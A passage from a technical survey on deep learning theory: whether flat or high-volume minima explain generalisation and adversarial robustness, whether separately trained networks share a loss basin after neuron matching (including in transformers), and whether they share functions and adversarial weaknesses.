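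More training data also removes bad classifiers, even if the choice among those that fit the data is random. A classifier that is wrong on 20% of inputs has a 2.8% chance of fitting 16 random examples, but only about two chances in 10 billion of fitting 100.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined this effect in binary networks, whose weights take only two values. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, rather than guessing weights at random until some fit the training data. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their training sets differed in size. If the trend continues in ordinary networks trained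 on tens of thousands of images, the gap that Peleg and Hein measured may mostly be a feature of very small training sets.

### Could gradient descent be the common cause?

If networks sampled at random from those that fit the training data generalise as well as networks trained by gradient descent, then generalisation does not require gradient descent, and its implicit bias cannot be a common cause of generalisation and fragility. The architecture and the data could still be a common cause, because they determine how much of weight space each kind of solution fills. If networks trained by gradient descent generalise better, the bias of gradient descent could be a common cause, but only if it also makes them more fragile than the random networks.

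Attacking the guessed networks would test this directly. Peleg and Hein instead roughly estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary, dividing the network's score at that image by the steepest slope of the score they found at any training or test image. Gradient descent produced larger estimated distances than guessing did, and the difference grew with network width. The bias of gradient descent therefore seems to improve both accuracy and robustness on these small tasks.

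This is compatible with the fragility that Frei and colleagues proved for clustered data. Frei and colleagues compared trained networks with the most robust ones possible, whereas Peleg and Hein compared them with typical randomly sampled ones. Gradient descent could easily be better than random sampling and still far from the best.

Chiang's slides also raise the possibility that volume in weight space favours fragile solutions. Chiang compares two decision boundaries, one filling more than 10,000 times as much weight space as the other, and asks whether a bias of this kind makes image classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. If accurate but fragile networks greatly outnumber accurate and robust ones, volume would be a common cause of good generalisation and adversarial examples, independent of gradient descent. Chiang leaves this question for future work, and one pair of boundaries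 is very little evidence.

Huang and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. When they plotted the boundaries of good and bad minima, the good boundary ran far from the training points, while the bad one left many points on small islands surrounded by the other class, where a slight change to the weights could misclassify them. They then built a dataset in which a simple circular boundary would have to pass through a very narrow gap between the classes. Training found irregular boundaries that kept farther away from most of the points, instead of the circle. If volume favours boundaries that stay away from the data, it should favour robustness as well as accuracy, at least compared with solutions that memorise the training set.

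### Why flatness might protect a network

The idea that volume favours robustness depends on a link between changes to the weights and changes to the input. For a linear classifier, the link is exact. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use it as their starting point. Let w be a row of weights and x an input, so that the score is wx. If an attacker adds Ax to the input, where A is a matrix, then

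w(x + Ax) = wx + wAx = (w + wA)x

Changing the input by Ax therefore has the same effect on the score as changing the weights by wA. We can write any perturbation δ of a nonzero input x as Ax by choosing A = δxᵀ/‖x‖², because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The equivalent weight change has length |wδ|/‖x‖, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. So changing the input by 2% of its length is equivalent to changing the weights by at most 2% of their length.

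For example, a classifier with weights (3, −2) gives the input (1, 0) a score of 3. Adding (−0.3, 0.2) to the input lowers the score to 1.7. Changing the weights to (1.7, −2) and leaving the input alone also gives 1.7.

A minimum can be flat on average and still leave some images easy to attack. Flatness usually means that the average loss over the whole training set hardly rises after a single small change to the weights. Perturbing an input is equivalent to changing the weights, so flatness might also limit how much an attacker can raise the loss. But an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image, each equivalent to a different change in the weights.

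Wu and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. If f is the network's score, B contains the hidden neurons' incoming weights and I measures how sensitive the score is to the neurons' biases, then

2 × average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖B‖⁴ + ‖I‖²

Here ∇ₓf is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. A network with small incoming weights and low sensitivity to its biases must have a small average input gradient. This limits how quickly the score changes near a typical input, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the score may be close to zero or the gradient may grow a short distance from the input.

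### How to make any minimum sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that common measures of flatness can change while the function a network computes stays the same. They used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α.

A network with one input, one hidden ReLU neuron and two positive weights, w₁ and w₂, outputs w₁w₂x for a positive input x. If the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and any positive weights whose product is 1 are a global minimum. The greatest curvature at such a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²).

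| w₁ | w₂ | Output at x = 1 | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.01 to w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | about 200 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | about 20,000 | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function and so generalise equally well, but the last minimum is 5,000 times as sharp as the first. A smaller w₁ would make it sharper still. In general, rescaling by α divides the second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies those for the second layer by α². Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent. In deeper networks, rescaling can often make many directions sharp at once.

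Volume has a similar problem. In the example, the output stays between 0.9 and 1.1 in the strip between the curves w₂ = 0.9/w₁ and w₂ = 1.1/w₁. The strip's area between w₁ = a and w₁ = b is 0.2 × ln(b/a), which grows without limit as b increases. Dinh and colleagues proved that in such networks every nonzero minimum lies in a region of infinite volume where the loss is nearly constant, so volume measured this way cannot distinguish good minima from bad ones.

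Supporters of flatness have several replies. Wu and colleagues note that training starts near zero and tends to keep the weights small, so it rarely produces such lopsided networks. Huang and colleagues adjusted for the scale of the weights before plotting the loss. Choosing a probability distribution over weights, as guess and check does, makes the total volume finite. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also limits the region around a network to weights that give nearly the same predictions. These choices make the volume hypothesis testable, but the answer may depend on the distribution.

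Another reply to the objection about rescaling between layers is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the table, w₁² times the curvature along w₁ is w₁² × 2w₂² = 2 in every row, so the objection no longer applies. Relative sharpness, the measure that Walter and colleagues use, works this way. But a measure that is unaffected by rescaling can still have little to do with robustness.

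Dinh and colleagues similarly warn that a small input gradient means little unless one also states the input's units. For example, recording pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the score's gradient 255 times smaller without changing any classification.

### Robust but sharp, flat but fragile

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training led to sharper minima. They had expected flatter ones, which might follow if flatness made networks robust. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, then trained it for another 200 epochs on equal numbers of original and adversarial images. They made three versions, each with a different attack, and plotted the loss around each network after adjusting for the scale of the weights.

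The original network had the smoothest landscape, although an iterative attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 reduced its accuracy from 92.6% to zero. After training on examples from that attack, the network had 51.2% accuracy under it but a sharper landscape. The version trained on one-step attacks had the sharpest landscape.

Prabhu and colleagues' result is only a limited counterexample to the claim that more robust networks sit at flatter minima. They judged sharpness by eye and made only one adversarial copy of each image for each attack. They also warn that continuing to train an already trained network may itself have led to sharper minima. Walter and colleagues cite later studies in which robust networks often lay in flatter regions and training for flatness improved robustness. But this improvement may be narrow, because in tests by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, such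 training helped only against weaknesses peculiar to one network.

Walter and colleagues worked out how much protection flatness can guarantee. They divided a network into the layers that compute its features and the last layer, which turns the features into class scores. An attack on the input changes the features, and because the last layer is linear, the identity above converts that change into an equivalent change to its weights. For a network at a minimum, they proved that an l2 perturbation of size δ raises the loss by at most

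δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

In this bound, κ is the relative sharpness at that input, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. The feature vector has length at least r, and L is the most the features can move per unit change in the input. Lower sharpness reduces the first term but not the second, so even a perfectly flat network has a limited guarantee. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and L = 10, the bound guarantees a loss increase below 1 only for perturbations up to about 0.0017. The proof also assumes that the loss has no slope at the minimum, which is only approximately true for a single image under the usual classification losses. Walter and colleagues present the bound as an explanation of how flatness matters, and do not claim that it is tight enough for practical use.

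Their formula for relative sharpness reveals a more basic problem. For one input, it is

κ = ‖w‖² × ‖φ‖² × (sum over classes of p(1 − p))

where w contains the last layer's weights, φ is the feature vector and p is the predicted probability of each class. The final factor is small when the network is confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99.

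Walter and colleagues used this to change the flatness of trained networks without retraining them, by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. A larger factor makes a confident network more confident and therefore flatter. For example, if two classes have scores 4 apart, multiplying the weights by 5 reduces the relative sharpness by a factor of about 340,000, even though ‖w‖² becomes 25 times larger.

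They then tracked the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 during weak attacks, with l2 perturbations of up to 0.025. In the flatter versions of the network, the loss stayed almost constant for longer, then rose abruptly. The versions differed only by a positive factor multiplying all the class scores. This factor doesn't change which score is highest, so every version had the same decision boundary, test accuracy and adversarial examples. Flatness of this kind can change enormously without affecting generalisation or robust accuracy, so it cannot be what links them.

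A stronger attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, pushed images past the boundary. Relative sharpness rose as the image approached the boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong label. The adversarial examples ended up in regions even flatter than those around the original images.

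## Whether separate training runs reach the same basin

A network with many spare weights can fit its training data with many different functions, but separate training runs might still end in the same place. To find out, researchers usually draw a straight line between the weights of two trained networks and measure the loss along it. For weights θ_A and θ_B, the *loss barrier* is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of [L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B)] − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

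The first network is at λ = 0, the second at λ = 1 and their average at λ = ½. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks lie in the same *basin*, a region of low loss that contains the whole line between them.

The barrier depends on the order of the neurons. In the two-neuron example at the start, networks A and B differ only in that order, yet the barrier between them is at least 1.13.

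### Curved paths and straight lines

In 2018, two groups found that low-loss paths connect independently trained networks, as long as the paths can bend. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes both methods. Garipov and colleagues joined the two networks with a chain of straight segments or a smooth curve. Draxler and colleagues started with a straight line, added points along it and repeatedly adjusted them until the path ran through regions of low loss. These results, known as *mode connectivity*, undermined the view that trained networks sit in isolated valleys.

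A curved path is only weak evidence that two networks have much in common. Unlike a straight line, it can go around a ridge, and it can do so in any of a huge number of directions. The networks along it can also change gradually from one function into another.

Frankle and colleagues (2020) used straight lines to measure the effect of randomness during training. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, but randomly varied the order of the data and the alterations to the images. According to Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, the copies ended in different basins in every case except a small network trained on MNIST. But copies that separated only after sharing the early part of their training could end in the same basin. Chance events early in training therefore strongly influence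 where a run ends. Kwok and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *The Butterfly Effect* that training trajectories are highly sensitive to initial conditions.

Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that these apparently different basins are mostly one basin, repeated for each possible order of the neurons. If so, one can reorder the neurons of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent so that no barrier remains between any two of them. As evidence, they found that barriers between independently trained networks were statistically similar to barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that the same similarity would appear if there were barriers everywhere, including between solutions that no reordering could bring together. A better test is to find the right order and measure any barrier that remains.

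### Matching neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to do this. The fastest, weight matching, reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, and

‖P − Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² − 2P·Q

so the closest order is the one with the largest inner product P·Q.

Suppose networks P and Q each have two inputs and three hidden neurons. The table lists every neuron's two incoming weights and its outgoing weight. Each cell contains the inner product of the weights of a neuron in P with those of a neuron in Q.

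| | Q1: (0, 3); −1 | Q2: (3, 1); 1 | Q3: (2, 0); 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: (3, 0); 1 | −1 | 10 | 7 |
| P2: (2, 2); 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| P3: (0, 2); −1 | 7 | 1 | −1 |

We need to choose one cell from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. This is an assignment problem, like giving three workers one job each, and fast algorithms solve it exactly. Taking the largest number first, by pairing P1 with Q2 for 10 points, limits the total to 22. Pairing P1 with Q3, P2 with Q2 and P3 with Q1 gives 23, and reduces the distance between the networks from 6 to 2.

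After matching, the average of the two networks behaves much better. P gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores of 5 and 0, and Q gives them 5 and −2. The average gives them 5 and −1 after matching, exactly halfway between P's and Q's scores, but 2.5 and 1.5 without matching.

Deeper networks are harder to match, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders for two or more hidden layers together is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always succeeds. Their algorithm instead solves the assignment problem for one layer at a time, in random order, holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This took 33 seconds for a ResNet50. In the few tests where they had scrambled a network's neurons, the algorithm recovered the original order in three or four passes.

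Their second method pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training images, instead of comparing weights. The third searches for the neuron order that gives the lowest loss for the network halfway between the two trained networks. It worked best but was by far the slowest.

### How much of the barrier disappears

For networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons trained on MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks of standard width still had barriers after weight matching. The barriers shrank as the networks became wider, and reached zero for very wide ResNets. For a ResNet50 of standard width on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%, and the halfway network classified 51% of images correctly.

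Later experiments confirm that width matters. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found in *BUMP* that ResNet-20 networks of standard and double width still had large barriers after matching. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce a zero barrier even with fully connected networks, although they trained on CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST.

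Width probably helps because a neuron in a large layer is more likely to have a close counterpart in the other network. Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023) developed a theory based on this idea in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, using the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another. But matching may not be necessary in very wide networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that even without reordering neurons, widening networks steadily improved their averages until the averages performed as well as the originals. A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore not good evidence that they differed only in the order of their neurons.

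Part of the remaining barrier is a side effect of averaging. If two matched neurons have outputs with the same variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has only (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of that variance, and the loss can build up from layer to layer. In 2022, Jordan and colleagues proposed REPAIR, which rescales the averaged network's activations to correct this. Kiss and colleagues credit it with extending the Git Re-Basin results to networks with batch normalisation, a common way of standardising activations, and to networks with no normalisation.

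Most of these experiments compare two networks at a time, but the conjecture requires one ordering of each network's neurons that works with all the other networks at once. Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out this difference in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They offer evidence for an intermediate claim, in which a single reordering connects each network in one sequence to its counterpart in another. They conjecture that the stronger claim also holds if the networks are wide enough.

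### When no reordering works

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a counterexample to the idea that all good solutions lie in one basin. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and a point is labelled positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, classify these points perfectly. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other tests them in the opposite order.

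The second network's neurons can be reordered in four ways. In two of them, the halfway network labels every point negative, and in the other two it labels a point positive whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. In all four cases, it is wrong on a quarter of the square. The two original networks compute the same score, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), at every point in the square. A barrier that no reordering removes can therefore separate two networks that agree on every input the data source can produce.

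Entezari and colleagues' conjecture covers only the solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds. Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so their example does not refute it. But the example does show that a single basin, where one exists, must be due partly to training and not just to the architecture. Ainsworth and colleagues could not say how training produces it.

A real counterexample would be very difficult to find, because there are far too many orders to check and a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable order exists. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for realistically wide networks. The failures they list include narrow networks, networks early in training, some combinations of optimiser and learning rate, and ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few reordering symmetries.

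Reordering neurons also does not remove other symmetries, such as rescaling. In the one-neuron network that outputs w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give the target of 1 at x = 1, but halfway between them the output is 25.5 and the squared error is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such error barriers can be arbitrarily large, in some cases even after reordering the neurons between two of the layers. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino et al., 2022) proposes algorithms that remove symmetries before comparing solutions.

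### Transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than the networks in these early experiments. Each attention head in a transformer turns every position in the input into a query vector and a key vector. The inner products of queries and keys determine how much information passes between positions. If we double one coordinate of every query and halve the same coordinate of every key, the inner products do not change. More generally, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix if we multiply the keys by its inverse transpose.

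The available symmetries depend on how the network represents position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) studied rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their position in the input. With these encodings, a change to the queries and keys cancels out only if it is compatible with all the rotations, which leaves far fewer symmetries.

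In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned transformers by reordering their neurons and attention heads and rotating the vectors that pass from layer to layer. In one version, learned matching, they trained the alignment. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) added the query and key symmetries and transformed both networks instead of one. The table shows their loss barriers for vision transformers (ViT) on ImageNet and for Pythia language models on text from Wikipedia.

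| Alignment | ViT-Small | ViT-Large | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.58 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.58 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 2.18 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen's method | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Every transformation leaves each network's function unchanged, so most of the original barrier came from how the weights represented the functions. The remaining barrier is small for the language models but not zero. A barrier of 0.18 means that, at the worst point on the line, the network gives the correct next piece of text about 16% less probability on average. Something besides size also affects the barrier, which stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size.

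Tran and colleagues were more pessimistic. They reliably found connections between networks when they retrained only the first attention layer from new random weights. When they retrained whole transformers, they found connections only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet or three large text collections. But they aligned the networks by comparing weights, and Li and Shen found that weight matching removes almost none of the barrier between large transformers, while learned alignment removes most of it. Tran and colleagues' alignment method may therefore explain why they found no connections on the larger datasets. They also warn that nobody can yet certify that an alignment is the best possible one.

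### Different optimisers and different data

Separate runs can use different optimisers. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice for large networks, with a newer optimiser called Muon. With weight decay of strength λ, AdamW favours solutions in which no single weight is larger than 1/λ, while Muon favours those in which no weight matrix stretches a vector by a factor of more than 1/λ. For sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, the researchers proved that the zero-loss solutions within each limit form a connected set, though the two sets may or may not overlap.

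They also constructed a problem in which two neurons have to fit several inputs and their negatives. A neuron without a bias can respond to an input or its negative, but not to both, so the two neurons have to divide each pair between them. Before the neurons can swap inputs, one of them has to pass through a point where it responds to neither. The other neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the network outputs zero for the remaining one, even though its target is nonzero. In this example, AdamW and Muon tend to reach different divisions, and every path between their solutions, straight or curved, has a loss of at least ½ somewhere.

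Small language models did not show such a separation. Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks with about 30 million weights on five text collections. After learned matching, straight lines between two AdamW networks had average barriers of 0.26 to 0.45, and those between two Muon networks had 0.18 to 0.43. Allowing the path one bend reduced every average to 0.06 or less. A bent path also connected an AdamW network to a Muon network, with the loss staying between 3.48 and 3.55, even though the two optimisers had produced weights with clearly different structures. Along this path, the stable rank of one weight matrix, roughly the number of directions in which it acts strongly, rose from 61 to 140.

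Hepburn and colleagues instead varied the data, training two copies of a network from the same starting weights on separate halves of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with the same mix of classes. With batches of 32 images, the two copies ended in different basins if the network was deep, but in the same basin if it had only one hidden layer. Larger batches or a lower learning rate could make both copies of a deeper network end in the same basin. They explain this with an estimate of the noise in training, ε(N/B − 1), where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. For half of CIFAR-10, increasing the batch from 32 to 1,024 images reduces this estimate by a factor of 33.

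They also found that a missing or small barrier can be misleading. For some networks with three hidden layers that had overfitted CIFAR-10, the test loss was nearly flat along the line between two of them, but the training loss had a barrier and training accuracy fell by about 80%. Averaging had made the networks less overconfident, which hid the barrier in the test loss. In other cases, the barrier was small but accuracy fell by up to 15%.

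### Different functions in one basin

A single basin can contain many minima that compute different functions. Suppose a linear model scores an input as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is (1, 1) with a target of 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss, so the loss landscape has a single basin, with no barrier between the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). But changing the input to (−0.1, 1) lowers the first model's score to −0.1 and leaves the second model's at 1, so this attack on the first model does not transfer to the second.

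Networks trained on images also differ within a basin. Kiss and colleagues matched pairs of ResNet-20 networks of 16 times the standard width and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. This raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, whereas moving each network the same distance in a random direction made almost no difference. The partner must therefore have learned something slightly different that was useful on new images. Ainsworth and colleagues averaged five matched MNIST networks and got a test loss 43% lower than the originals, although test accuracy fell slightly.

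Generative models show a larger difference. Yao and colleagues found a curved path between two independently trained image-generating diffusion models by taking many small steps and retraining the network after each one to bring the loss back down. The loss stayed low throughout, but networks in the middle generally produced worse images than those at the ends, by a standard measure of image quality.

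Sharing a basin can still be associated with similar behaviour. Ainsworth and colleagues cite *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja and colleagues, 2022), in which some networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights ended in separate basins that corresponded to different strategies for generalising. Hepburn and colleagues found that ResNets from one basin made the same mistake on 19.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10.5% for networks from different random starts. However, they took the same-basin networks from the line between two trained networks, so extra agreement is to be expected.

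Franke and colleagues tested whether averaging matched networks changes how easily adversarial examples fool them. They trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and merged them in pairs, then merged the results in pairs, and so on. They attacked the networks with a one-step gradient method and with DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest decision boundary. Under weak attacks, the original networks did better because the merged ones had lost some accuracy in merging. Under stronger attacks, the merged networks had higher robust accuracy, and those that combined the most originals did best. Ordinary training with an l2 penalty on the weights generally gave more robustness than merging.

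They attribute the gain to averaging, which disturbs the weights much as random noise would and so acts as a mild regulariser. Their evidence is that merging reduced both the size of the weights and an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input. Neither reduction is strong evidence by itself. Averaging shrinks weight vectors that point in different directions even when it does nothing useful, and scaling down every layer of a ReLU network with no biases lowers the bound but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The attack results are better evidence, and they suggest that networks can differ in robustness even when they are close enough to merge with only a moderate loss of accuracy.

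## Whether separately trained networks share a function and its weaknesses

To find out whether separately trained networks share weaknesses, researchers have to compare how the networks respond to inputs, because networks in the same loss basin can have different weaknesses and a loss barrier can separate networks that compute the same function.

Test accuracy alone does not show whether separately trained networks share a function. Two networks that each classify 95% of test images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. Konda's 50 networks agreed slightly more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. That could mean they learned similar functions, or only that some cases are hard for any network.

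Equally accurate models can disagree about individual inputs, which Sarwate (2023) calls churn in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*. Its causes include different starting weights, a different order of training examples and parallel execution on graphics processors. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) states that retraining the same model on the same data can change a prediction by an amount about as large as the prediction itself.

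### Agreement where there is no correct label

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared networks on inputs where accurate networks can still disagree. They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random and took the plane through them in the space of all possible images. They recorded the class each network assigned to 2,500 points on the plane. Nearly all of these points are mixtures of the three images and have no correct label. The reproducibility score is the share of points on which two networks agree, averaged over 500 planes.

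The table gives scores for runs that were trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and differed only in their randomness. MLPMixer is an image architecture that uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Architecture | Test accuracy | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| MLPMixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% |

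Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy must agree on at least 90.6% of test images, so their predictions differ more on inputs that lie between the images than on the images themselves. The vision transformer was less accurate than MLPMixer but more reproducible, so agreement doesn't simply follow accuracy.

The convolutional networks all had similar decision regions, but the vision transformer, MLPMixer and a fully connected network differed clearly from them and from one another. This counts against BenShmuel's expectation that different architectures learn similar boundaries. BenShmuel could reply that the less accurate architectures never reached the best boundary, but the argument would then apply only to architectures that do.

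The effect of width fits the one-minimum view better. A wider network has more spare weights, so in theory it can fit the training data with more functions. Yet separate runs of the wider convolutional networks agreed more, and runs of the widest agreed most. Training must therefore be selecting from a small part of the functions these networks could express.

The trend does not hold at every width. Somepalli and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. Near the minimum width needed to fit all the labels, the networks' decision regions broke into many small pieces that differed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions and reproduced them better.

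Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains networks towards flat minima, raised the ResNet-18 score from 83.7% to 87.2%. This fits the finding by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues that the method removes many weaknesses specific to one network.

These scores provide little direct evidence about adversarial examples, because each plane contains directions from one real image to another, while an attacker can move in thousands of other directions. Two networks could agree almost everywhere on such planes and still have their nearest boundaries in different places.

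### A shared path through training

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks throughout training. They treated a network's predicted probabilities for all the training images as one point in a very large space, which has 450,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10. The distance between networks u and v is

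−(1/N) × sum over images of log(sum over classes of √(p_u p_v))

where N is the number of images, and p_u and p_v are the probabilities that the two networks give to a class. For a single image with two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.11 apart, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.51 apart.

Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, starting weights and other settings, and saved 151,407 snapshots during training. By their measure, a three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the pattern of distances between the snapshots, and a 50-dimensional map preserved 98%. Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths, but the optimiser and the regularisation had little effect on the path. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Even networks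 that had first learned random labels soon joined the others.

The networks' similar paths through this space are more interesting than their similar endpoints. Any network that fits the training data must end near the same point, but networks could get there by learning the images in different orders.

But networks that follow a similar route on training images do not necessarily compute a similar function on new ones. The fully connected networks had a median error of 1.5% on training images and 39.7% on test images, while the large ResNets had 0.0% and 9.6%. The networks that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas first trained on random labels are a clearer example. Plain gradient descent then fit them to the correct training labels, but they still generalised badly.

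### Equal accuracy, different failures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on data from other sources.

Underspecification differs from a conflict built into the data, where the most accurate classifier relies on the wrong feature. One skin-lesion classifier, for instance, relied on the surgical ink that doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink predicts the label in that collection, the most accurate classifier has to use it, so separate training runs should produce classifiers that all fail in the same way when the ink is missing. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce different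 classifiers that are equally accurate on the collection, and those classifiers can fail in different ways.

To tell these cases apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They then stress-tested the models, for example on photographs with added noise or on separate groups of patients. Models with about the same ordinary test accuracy had different stress-test results. This happened in every application they studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

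If training always found the same function, the random seed would not matter even on shifted data, but it does. The one-minimum view can therefore hold only for inputs close to the training distribution, or only approximately. This restriction is serious because adversarial examples often lie where the data source produces almost no inputs.

Networks that respond differently to noisy photographs can still be vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction. D'Amour and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues as an example of a conflict built into the data. If accurate classifiers have to use a particular non-robust feature, they will share that weakness however much they otherwise differ. Researchers can find out how much weakness the networks share only by attacking them.

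### Equal functions make every input attack transfer

If two networks compute the same function, any change to an input has the same effect on both outputs. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this holds even when the networks' internal representations differ, and that attacks on those representations usually do not transfer from one network to the other.

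Suppose the last hidden layer of one network turns an image into the numbers (2, 1), and the output weights are (1, 0). The score is 2. A second network computes the same numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and has output weights (0, 1), so the two scores are always equal. An attacker who can alter the hidden layer can lower the first network's score to −1 by adding (−3, 0), but the same addition leaves the second network's score at 2 because its first output weight is zero. Any change to the image, however, moves both scores equally.

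Gupta and colleagues also considered a random rotation of the hidden layer. The internal attack's effect on the second network then averages zero. For a layer with H numbers, its typical size is 1/√H of the effect on the first network, or about 4% when H is 512.

The test of this distinction used ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed and had about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack had to find one change that would make a network classify 20 images of the same class as another chosen class. Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attack had not used. Changes to hidden layers rarely worked on other networks, though some changes to the first layer did.

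This is evidence that networks trained from different seeds share some weaknesses, but the attacks were large. The smallest limit on the change to each pixel value was 0.25, well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03). A change of that size may contain visible traces of the target class. Each change also had to work on 20 images at once, so it could not rely on irregularities in the decision boundary near a single image.

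If an attack works on one network and fails on another, the two networks' functions differ at that input. Only about half of Nakkiran's standard adversarial examples fooled a new network with the same architecture and training data, so the two networks cannot have computed the same function on perturbed images. Their functions may still have been similar, since a success rate of about half is far above chance.

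### How many directions two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations of an image, all at right angles to one another, that each fooled one network. They then tried the same perturbations on a second network. This measured how many independent directions an attacker could use against the first network, and how many of them also worked against the second.

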